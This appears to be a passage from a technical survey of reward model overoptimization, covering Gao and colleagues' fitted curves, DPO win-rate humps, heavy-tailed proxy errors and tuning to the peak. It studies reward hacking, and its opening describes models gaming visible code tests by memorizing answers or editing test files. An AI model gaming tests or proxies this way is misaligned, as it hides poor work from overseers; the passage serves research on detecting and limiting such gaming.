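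For code, researchers can catch many false accepts by running each solution against tests that the policy never trained on. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*, that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

Hidden tests can also reject correct code. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's samples that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong. Treating the extended tests as the correct standard would have roughly doubled the count of false accepts. Machine-written tests can be worse. When language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

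Code can fail a hidden test because it has an ordinary bug or because it games the visible tests. To tell these apart and measure the gaming rate, researchers add a detector, a program or language model that looks for signs such as memorized test answers or edits to the test files. A detector can miss a trick its designers didn't anticipate, which makes the measured rate too low. If the visible pass rate climbs while the hidden one stays flat and the detector finds nothing, someone should read the code.

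### Questions to ask of a published curve

The first question is what judges quality and how that judge is related to the proxy. A gold model that labelled the proxy's training data, or comes from the same model family, is likely to share some of the proxy's errors. Agreement between the proxy and gold curves is then weaker evidence of quality than agreement with people or hidden tests.

It also matters which outputs the judge was checked on. Mahmoud and colleagues measured verifier agreement on responses from the untrained policy, and compared the panel with experts on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Neither check covered outputs from the end of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They note that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning.

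Finally, researchers should check how far the optimized outputs lie from the judge's own training data. Bai and colleagues compared the scores of a policy's outputs with those of the responses used to train the reward model. The helpfulness scores fell in the usual range, but the harmlessness scores lay at its upper edge, where the reward model had few training examples. The outputs at the right-hand end of a curve are usually the least like the judge's training data, so the gold score is least reliable where researchers look for a peak or a collapse. Collecting a few hundred human votes on those outputs, or even carefully reading a hundred of them, can reveal more than another thousand automatic scores.

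## The curves fitted to best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct preference training

Researchers usually compare a new sweep with two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning. Each formula's two coefficients determine where and how high the gold score peaks, and where it collapses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried the reinforcement learning formula on a family of training methods that have no separate reward model, and found that it fitted well, but so did a formula with a different shape.

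### The 2022 experiment

All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The initial policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and OpenAI's researchers had already fine-tuned it on human demonstrations of following instructions. In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used the same initial policy throughout and varied only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that had learned almost nothing. Each proxy trained on 90,000 of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons.

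They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO without a KL penalty. They rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of zero for the initial policy. A gold score of 1 therefore means the responses are, on average, one standard deviation better than the initial policy's.

The gold score first rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues found formulas for these curves by trying various forms, not by deriving them from a theory:

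- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL distance. The coefficients α and β have to be fitted separately for each method, and they depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the β of exponential tilting.)

The expression in brackets is the average gain in gold score per unit of d. For best-of-n, it falls linearly as d increases. For reinforcement learning, it falls by the same amount each time d doubles, so the decline slows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of d lowers it by about 0.35.

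The best-of-n formula later held when tested at values of n much larger than those used to fit it. Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar curves on the WebGPT question-answering task, though they give no fits for it.

### Where best-of-n peaks

Multiplying out the best-of-n formula gives R = αd − βd², which is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d and therefore four times the KL distance of the peak.

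If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Four samples are enough for more than half of the possible gain. Going from 64 samples to 1,400 takes 22 times as many samples and raises the gold score by only 0.10. The peak is so broad that the gold score stays within about 8% of its maximum from n = 64 to n = 60,000. With a proxy this good, a collapse would take 200 billion samples per prompt, so nobody would ever observe one.

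With a worse proxy, the gold score collapses at values of n that are easy to reach. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the gold score peaks at only 0.5, when n is about 6, and falls back to zero by about n = 150.

The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum gold scores mistakenly gives the maximum as α/2β. That expression is the location of the peak, and the maximum score is α²/4β. In the example above, the caption's formula gives 2.5 instead of 1.25. The two expressions are equal only when α is 2.

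### Where reinforcement learning peaks

The slope of the reinforcement learning formula is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At the peak, the expression in brackets equals β, so the peak's height is β times its d. The gold score returns to zero when log d = α/β. There, d is e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak, and the KL distance is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

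With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a height of 1.36. The curve falls back to zero at about 55 nats. With β = 0.2, as in the best-of-n example, the peak would be at almost 3,000 nats, so the coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable, even though they have the same names. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, which makes it sensitive to small errors in either coefficient. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats.

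Dividing d and R by their values at the peak removes both coefficients. If x is the rescaled d, the rescaled R is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| d relative to the peak | KL distance relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
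| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | −195% | 0% |

In practice, overshooting the peak is usually more dangerous with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, although the table suggests the opposite. Going far past the peak with best-of-n takes an impractical number of samples. In the earlier example, reaching four times the peak's KL distance meant going from 1,400 samples to 200 billion. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the gold score of such a run peaks after 1,000 steps, the formula predicts a collapse at around 2,700 steps, which a developer could easily reach by leaving the run on for too long.

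The table also shows why it is hard to distinguish the formulas using data. Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the value of d at the peak, they differ by at most 14% of the peak gain. Separating them requires accurate measurements at values of d far from the peak.

### Rejected formulas and the problem at the origin

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small amounts of training. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, so the curve starts with an infinite slope. A small change to a policy should change the gold score roughly in proportion to d, so the slope at the origin should be finite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin.

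Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than √2 times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula exceeds this limit whenever d is below 0.44, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. At d = 0.1, the formula gives a gain of 0.22, but the limit is 0.14.

Gao and colleagues tried two alternatives with a finite slope at the origin. The first, d(α − β log(1 + d)), includes the 1 so that the logarithm is zero when d is zero. It was substantially worse at predicting the gold score at KL distances beyond the range it was fitted to. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would have added a third coefficient. The second, d(α − βdᵞ), already has a third coefficient, the exponent γ, and the best fits had small values of γ.

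When γ is close to zero, dᵞ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the expression in brackets becomes (α − β) − βγ log d. This is the chosen logarithmic formula with different names for the coefficients. When γ = 1, the power law is exactly the best-of-n formula. The two published formulas are therefore the ends of one family, in which the collapse occurs at (1 + γ)^(1/γ) times the d of the peak. This factor is 2 for γ = 1 and approaches e as γ approaches zero.

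The formulas also limit the shapes a fit can take. Wahi reports that the analysis by Khalaf and colleagues allows four shapes: a rise followed by a fall, steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The best-of-n formula can represent all four if α and β can be negative or zero. With a positive β, the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so it always rises first and can't represent an immediate decline. Neither formula can represent a permanent plateau. If the gold score in an experiment levels off, the formula alone will make a fit with positive coefficients predict a collapse beyond the range of the data.

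### The missing formula for the proxy score

Gao and colleagues also wanted a formula for the proxy score, which would have let them predict the gap between the proxy and gold scores. For best-of-n, the proxy score looked almost linear in d, but it curved slightly downwards, and a linear fit did not work well. They then tried the formulas they had used for the gold score. For best-of-n, these gave much smaller values of β, as expected for a score that keeps rising. But for both methods, the fits systematically underestimated the proxy score at larger KL distances.

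The likely reason is that the proxy score curve bends early on, then seems to grow roughly in proportion to d. A formula fitted mainly to the early part predicts that growth will keep slowing.

### What the KL penalty changed

In the runs with different KL penalties, where the policy and proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, the penalty acted like stopping early. It left α and β unchanged and determined only how far along the curve a run went. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same distance would give the same gold score with less computation.

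In these runs, the KL penalty didn't raise the peak, but a penalty strong enough to hold the policy before the peak still prevents overoptimization, without anyone having to choose when to stop. The developer still has to choose the penalty's strength, which requires the same knowledge of where the peak lies.

Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO, and they warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. They do not know why PPO's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, even though both slow the growth in KL distance in much the same way.

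### Training in rounds

The reinforcement learning formula also yields a prediction for developers who replace the reward model during training. Suppose they divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Each round then covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

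Splitting a distance d equally into k rounds increases the gain by βd log k compared with a single round. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round over a distance of 7.4 ends with a gold score of zero. Four rounds over the same total distance give a gold score of 5.1, because each round stops before its gold score peaks.

The prediction can't hold for large k, because a hundred rounds that each stop at the peak would improve the gold score by an implausible 136 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down above some maximum k and below some minimum distance per round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) has since studied training in rounds with small open models. It uses a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 million and 160 million, and 6,000 steps of PPO, and plots the gold score against KL distance for each round.

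### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference training skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its best-known version is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which starts from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, that ideal policy is the exponentially tilted one,

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ).

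(Papers on DPO write β for λ. A different letter avoids confusion with the β of the curves.) Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, so the difference in reward between the preferred response and the rejected one, called the margin m, is λ times the difference between their log-ratios. A developer can then use human comparisons to train the policy directly to have a positive margin on each pair. The policy's own probabilities replace a separate reward model, and researchers call λ log(π/π₀) the *implicit reward*. In the standard version, the policy doesn't generate any responses during training.

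Rafailov and colleagues compared three methods that differ in how they penalize a given margin.

| Method | Loss | Effect once the margin is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | keeps pushing the margin up, but more and more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | stops pushing |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | pushes the margin back towards 1 |

A smaller strength λ gives the policy a larger KL budget, so the policy tends to move further. To reach a margin of 1, the log-ratios of the two responses have to differ by 1/λ, which is 2 nats if λ = 0.5 and 100 nats if λ = 0.01.

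### Humps in direct preference training

The experiments used the same Reddit summarization task as the human-judged sweep of 2020, with 92,000 comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and tried seven values of λ for each size and method. Each run lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data. They measured quality by win rate, the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between two runs may be noise.

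With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance increased. The fall often began early. Runs with large KL budgets performed best after only a quarter of the data, and their win rate then declined while the KL distance kept growing. A developer who completed the epoch, as is normal, would have ended up with a worse model than one who stopped at that point.

IPO reached lower KL distances than the other two methods at the same λ and was less prone to overoptimization, which is consistent with its loss pushing large margins back. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further at the same λ, performed poorly, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. These results can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a better reward model, because in direct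 preference training the same network is both.

Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends when they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, so the hump is not specific to Pythia or to summaries.

### The formula and its rivals

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. They were somewhat surprised by its accuracy. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL distance.

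The comparison with a quadratic in KL distance is weak evidence for the reinforcement learning formula. Near the starting point, that quadratic rises in proportion to the KL distance, or d², much less steeply than either of Gao and colleagues' formulas. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, had about the same error as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a steep rise followed by a gradual fall, and they support using d as the axis, but they don't favour the logarithm over the parabola. The choice matters for anyone who extends the curve, because the parabola falls back to its starting value at four times the KL distance of the peak, and the logarithmic form does so at 7.4 times.

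A win rate is also an awkward substitute for a gold score because it must stay between 0% and 100%, while both formulas fall without limit. A curve can therefore fit well within the range of the data and still predict impossible win rates outside it.

*RePO* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about what a good fit means. Its preference training method needs no initial policy for comparison, so there is no KL distance to calculate. The paper replaces d with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses during training, and reports that the formula still describes the win rates accurately. A flexible curve with one hump will fit many datasets that have one hump, so if the same two-coefficient formula fits with a different quantity, its fit is weak evidence about KL distance in particular.

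### Length and other warning signs

Longer summaries could explain some of these results, because preference data often favour long responses and DPO exaggerates this tendency. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL distance, but it did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. The corrected model had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than the standard model at small KL budgets. Training evidently exploits other features as well as length.

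They predicted the implicit reward from the number of tokens alone to see how much of it was a reward for length. Length explained more of the reward's variation in smaller models and in runs with smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features of the preferred responses.

A developer who watches only the usual training statistics could pass the peak without noticing. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models were better at both, and the relationship disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative.

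Developers also worry when the probability of the preferred responses falls, as it often does during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the size of this fall and found the same hump. The win rate rose with small decreases in probability and dropped only when the decrease became large, so a falling probability does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

### Why a policy can drift without a reward model to exploit

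In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses during training, and the proxy may overrate some of them. Standard DPO trains without generating new responses, so its decline in quality needs a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preference comparisons don't constrain the policy enough.

Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains two contradictory votes, one for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, and so does one that gives each of them 1% and C the remaining 98%, even though C was never compared with anything and may be nonsense. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction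 of all possible responses, so training can shift probability to many responses that were never compared.

A test of the idea used a small artificial problem in which the probability of every possible sequence could be tracked. A simple neural network learned from three demonstrations and then from a single comparison. With all three methods, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences that appeared in neither response of the pair. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as expected if many solutions achieve the same loss. The example is deliberately extreme, since one comparison constrains a policy far less than 92,000 do. It shows that the drift can happen but does not establish that drift caused the decline in the summarization runs.

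Researchers dispute whether this is the same phenomenon as in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that it is not, because a DPO policy overfits its training data, whereas a reinforcement learning policy explores and finds responses that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking is not well defined for direct methods. The difference affects the remedy, since a more robust reward model would help in reinforcement learning, but standard DPO has no such model to improve. The cause matters less for deciding when to stop, because the win rate peaks in both cases.

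### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the hump in direct preference training more clearly than it supports any particular formula. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeats the comparison on a summarization task with three random seeds and two epochs of training. It uses a gold reward model instead of GPT-4 as the judge and plots the results with Gao and colleagues' curve. At a weak penalty (λ = 0.01), most of the existing methods overoptimized, including some with safeguards meant to prevent it. The exceptions were χPO, an existing method, and the paper's own IS-DPO, which kept the policy at a much lower KL distance. So the fall also occurs without GPT-4 as the judge, though not with every loss.

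*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes curves that rise and then fall as common in direct methods. It compares ways of controlling the KL penalty at four values of λ from 0.5 to 0.01, and its variant of DPO reached a higher peak performance than standard DPO. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, by contrast, the penalty only determined how far a run went along a fixed curve.

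Aouad and colleagues did the closest follow-up work on best-of-n. They summarize the earlier result as a gain that grows with the square root of the KL distance and then declines. The best-of-n formula gives this growth when d is small. They fitted the height of the peak against the amount of preference data but did not refit α and β, so their work does not show whether a parabola is still the best description of the curve.

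*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* studies *online DPO*, a hybrid in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and an AI judge picks the winner of each pair. This brings back a proxy that the policy can exploit. In one run, where the judge reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating by the gold judge climbed to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by step 460. (Elo ratings, familiar from chess, summarize wins and losses. On the usual scale, a gap of 300 points means that the gold judge would prefer the better policy's story about 85% of the time.)

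In the same study, a sweep over λ with a judge that answered directly gave no such evidence against weak penalties. The highest gold rating rose from 357 at λ = 0.1 to 1,122 at λ = 0.002, the weakest penalty tried, though it didn't rise at every step. The corresponding KL distances were only about 0.06 and 0.9 nats, so these runs may have ended before any peak. The distances are also uncertain, because the researchers smoothed the KL values before saving them and some of the saved values are negative, which a true KL distance can't be. The researchers decline to derive a safe limit from these values.

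## Why true quality rises, then falls or levels off

The fitted formulas describe how true quality rises and then falls, but they don't explain why. A short probability argument explains the early rise. Explaining the fall requires further assumptions about the proxy's errors, and some very inaccurate proxies never cause a fall.

### A limit on the early rise

Suppose the true scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved K nats from the initial one can then have raised its average true score by at most σ√(2K), whichever score the developer optimized. Aouad and colleagues prove this with the *entropy inequality*, which holds for any function f of a response:

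average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

The proof has four steps.

1. Let f be t times the difference between a response's true score and the initial average, where t is any positive number. The left-hand side is then t times the gain in true score.
2. For a normal distribution, the average of e^f under the initial policy is exp(t²σ²/2), so its logarithm is t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing both sides by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
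4. This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

With σ = 1, the limit is 1.41 at 1 nat, 2.83 at 4 nats and 4.24 at 9 nats. Optimizing the true score itself by exponential tilting reaches the limit exactly, and best-of-n comes close. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 when the limit is 1.92, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 when it is 3.44. (Limited preference data impose a second ceiling, which doesn't depend on K.)

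Only step 2 uses the normal distribution. Bounded scores satisfy a similar inequality, so the square root doesn't depend on the scores being exactly normal.

### Independent noise never reverses the rise

Now return to the proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and call the two parts X and Z. Gao and colleagues show that, for responses with a given proxy score, average true quality is higher than in the initial policy by the fraction

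Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of the amount by which the proxy score exceeds its own average. The fraction comes from ordinary linear regression. The slope for predicting X from the proxy is their covariance divided by the proxy's variance, and the covariance is Var(X), because the noise is unrelated to X.

For example, if true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75, their variances are 1 and 0.5625. The proxy score then has a variance of 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25, and true quality accounts for 64% of that variance. Tilting the policy by K nats raises the proxy score by 1.25√(2K) and true quality by 64% of that increase.

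| KL distance (nats) | Rise in proxy score | Rise in true quality | Rise with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The noise removes a fifth of the possible gain at every budget, so stopping early would only forgo improvement. Gao and colleagues' proof also holds, up to a small error, for noise that is not normally distributed but stays within narrow limits. Since their gold scores did fall, they conclude that their proxies had some other kind of error.

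### What a fall requires

As β increases under exponential tilting, average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy score and true quality. This covariance is taken over the current policy's responses, not the initial policy's. Quality therefore rises while the current policy's higher-scoring responses are also better, and falls once they are worse. In the example with normal noise, the covariance stays at Var(X) however far the policy moves.

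A proxy with a constant error, as in Wahi's example, never produces a peak, because its covariance with the true score equals the true score's variance, which can't be negative. But a proxy that is nearly perfect on ordinary responses can still produce a peak if it fails on the responses that optimization makes more likely.

A proxy score may fail because it extrapolates. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

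A toy version of this reproduces the best-of-n formula. Let the proxy score U have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the initial policy, and let the average true quality of responses with proxy score U be aU − cU². Tilting by K nats raises the average of U to √(2K), or √2·d, without changing its spread. The gain in true quality is therefore

√2·a·d − 2c·d²

which is the parabola d(α − βd) with α = √2·a and β = 2c. In this model, a determines how well the proxy ranks ordinary responses, and c how badly it extrapolates. The coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2 from the earlier example correspond to a = 0.71 and c = 0.1. The peak then comes when the average proxy score is 3.5 standard deviations above its starting value. Only about 1 in 5,000 of the initial policy's responses scores that high, so a test set of ordinary responses would contain almost no evidence of the problem.

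The toy model offers a possible reason for the parabola but doesn't prove that real reward models work this way.

True quality can also fall without any failure of extrapolation, if the size of the proxy's errors depends on true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a proxy whose errors average zero at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction. For the rest, it adds normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2. Suppose a developer keeps only responses with a proxy score above some threshold.

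| Threshold on the proxy score | Average true quality of the kept responses |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

A low threshold removes the bad responses. A higher one mostly selects mediocre responses with lucky errors, because these outnumber the outstanding ones. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it actually approaches 1, because better mediocre responses need less luck to pass. Their point still holds, because average quality would grow without limit if errors of this kind were independent.

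### Heavy-tailed error

Rare but enormous errors can have the same effect even when they are independent of quality. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a glitch that earns it the highest possible score regardless of its quality, and the proxy is otherwise perfect. If true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, best-of-n gives the following averages.

| n | Chance that no sample has the glitch | Average true quality |
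|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

At large n, best-of-n almost always returns a glitch, and glitches are of average quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for *heavy-tailed* errors. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a large value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with a power law. When a proxy score is the sum of true quality and such an error, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error. The average quality of responses above a score threshold then returns to its initial value as the threshold rises, provided that quality and error are independent, extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, and the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*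 (2024) similarly finds that if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true quality, the proxy and true quality are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

The paper's title refers to a theorem about KL penalties. If the initial policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any positive distance ε, some policy has an average proxy score above M and a KL distance from the initial policy below ε. The theorem doesn't require independence, but it does require the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in standard training on human feedback.

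The proof works by raising the probability of a few extreme outputs. Suppose the initial policy's proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses, and a policy that produces them in 1% of responses raises its average proxy score by about 15 at a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gets the same gain at a KL distance of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses would raise the average by 10 and take about 10 nats, and a higher threshold would not reduce the KL distance needed for the same gain.

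In the second policy, 99,999 out of 100,000 responses are as good as before. The average proxy score is much higher, but the KL distance is close to zero and average true quality has barely changed. So with heavy-tailed errors, even a strong KL penalty can't guarantee that a high-scoring policy is good. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

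The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example, training would have to discover outputs that the initial policy produces at most once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL distance would more likely grow together in ordinary training with a penalty. They also point out that limiting the range of the reward rules out the problem, but works poorly when extreme values matter. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

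The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. For example, the scores Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was extremely improbable. Writing it 1% of the time would move a policy 13.35 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02. These tests are only indirect evidence about the proxy's errors because they measure the tail of the whole proxy score, and no search can cover every possible text.

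If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the falls in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute those falls to dependence between error and quality, since optimizing a policy toward high error may also give it features people dislike. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### How many times the curve can turn

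For best-of-n, only the ranking matters. Let u be a response's proxy rank, from 0 to 1, and q(u) the average true quality at that rank. Since best-of-n selects rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the expected true score is the integral of q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. Integration by parts gives its slope as n grows:

∫ q′(u) · uⁿ · log(1/u) du

This is a weighted sum of q′(u), the rate at which quality changes with rank. The weight peaks near u = 1 − 1/n, so at n = 100, whether more samples help depends mainly on whether quality is rising or falling around the 99th percentile of the proxy score. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. The curve eventually levels off at the true quality of the highest-ranked responses, and it ends in a collapse only if those responses are no better than the initial average.

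In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues use this approach to argue that the true score has at most one turning point. Their theorem covers any method with a single setting θ, such as n, that meets these conditions:

- Raising θ always increases the probability of higher-ranked responses relative to lower-ranked ones.
- The rate at which the log-probability of a response changes with θ is continuous in its rank and always greater for a higher rank.
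- True quality is bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions if no two responses have the same proxy score. So does *best-of-Poisson*, the paper's method, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. At the same average proxy score, the KL distance of best-of-Poisson exceeds that of exponential tilting by at most 0.007 nats.

The conclusion is too strong because it allows q, the true quality along the proxy's ranking, to have any shape. For example, q(u) = 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³ meets all the conditions, but the expected true score is 0.150 at n = 1, 0.160 at n = 2, 0.151 at n = 10 and 0.158 at n = 100, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that changes with θ, which the theorem doesn't allow. The slope formula supports a weaker claim, that the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than q does. If q rises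 and then falls, the curve has at most one peak.

In the analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, the shape of the curve depends on how quality changes at the two ends of the ranking.

| Quality at the low end of the ranking | Quality at the high end | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| rises with rank | rises with rank | steady improvement |
| rises with rank | falls with rank | rise, then fall ("reward hacking") |
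| falls with rank | rises with rank | fall, then rise ("reward grokking") |
| falls with rank | falls with rank | immediate decline |

The highest-ranked responses determine what happens at large n, but the start of the curve depends on the whole ranking. Suppose quality rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest-ranked tenth of responses, then falls steadily back to 0 over the rest. According to the table, average quality should rise and then fall, but it drops from 0.50 with one sample to 0.37 with two.

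True quality levels off when it stops changing with proxy rank among the top-ranked responses. The proxy still separates poor responses from good ones but does not distinguish among the good ones.

### Tuning to the peak

Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and KL distance keep rising. For a curve with one hump, the threshold is the peak budget. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it in three steps.

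1. Collect a proxy score and a true score for each of a set of responses from the initial policy.
2. Replace the proxy scores with ranks, which gives an estimate of q(u).
3. Solve numerically for the n at which the slope of the curve is zero.

For soft best-of-n, the algorithm keeps n fixed and adjusts β until true quality and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the selected responses, which is the same covariance condition as before.

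HedgeTune doesn't need the policy's probabilities, and a developer has to collect the true scores only once, for instance from a stronger judge that is too expensive for regular use. But those scores must cover the part of the ranking where the peak lies. Among 1,000 randomly sampled responses, only about ten are in the top 1%, so the estimate for n = 100 depends mostly on a few dozen responses, and the estimate for n = 1,000 depends mostly on a handful.

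The paper's main test had far more data than that. A gold reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise. In runs with overoptimization, tuning recovered the peak. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, the best setting was not to use the proxy. The test shows that the peak can be found with plenty of labels, but not how few would be enough.

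In a synthetic test, the researchers made the proxy disagree with true quality only on the 5% of responses it scored highest. Once n reached roughly 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned β scored about 10% higher on true quality than ordinary best-of-n. A developer who tunes n alone can only stop sampling earlier, but a smaller β lets them draw many samples without always taking the one with the highest proxy score.

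### Coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how close best-of-n can get to a better policy, called the comparator. The gap depends on the proxy's error and on *coverage*, which is how likely the initial policy is to produce the responses the comparator would write. They measure the error ε as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true scores on the initial policy's responses.

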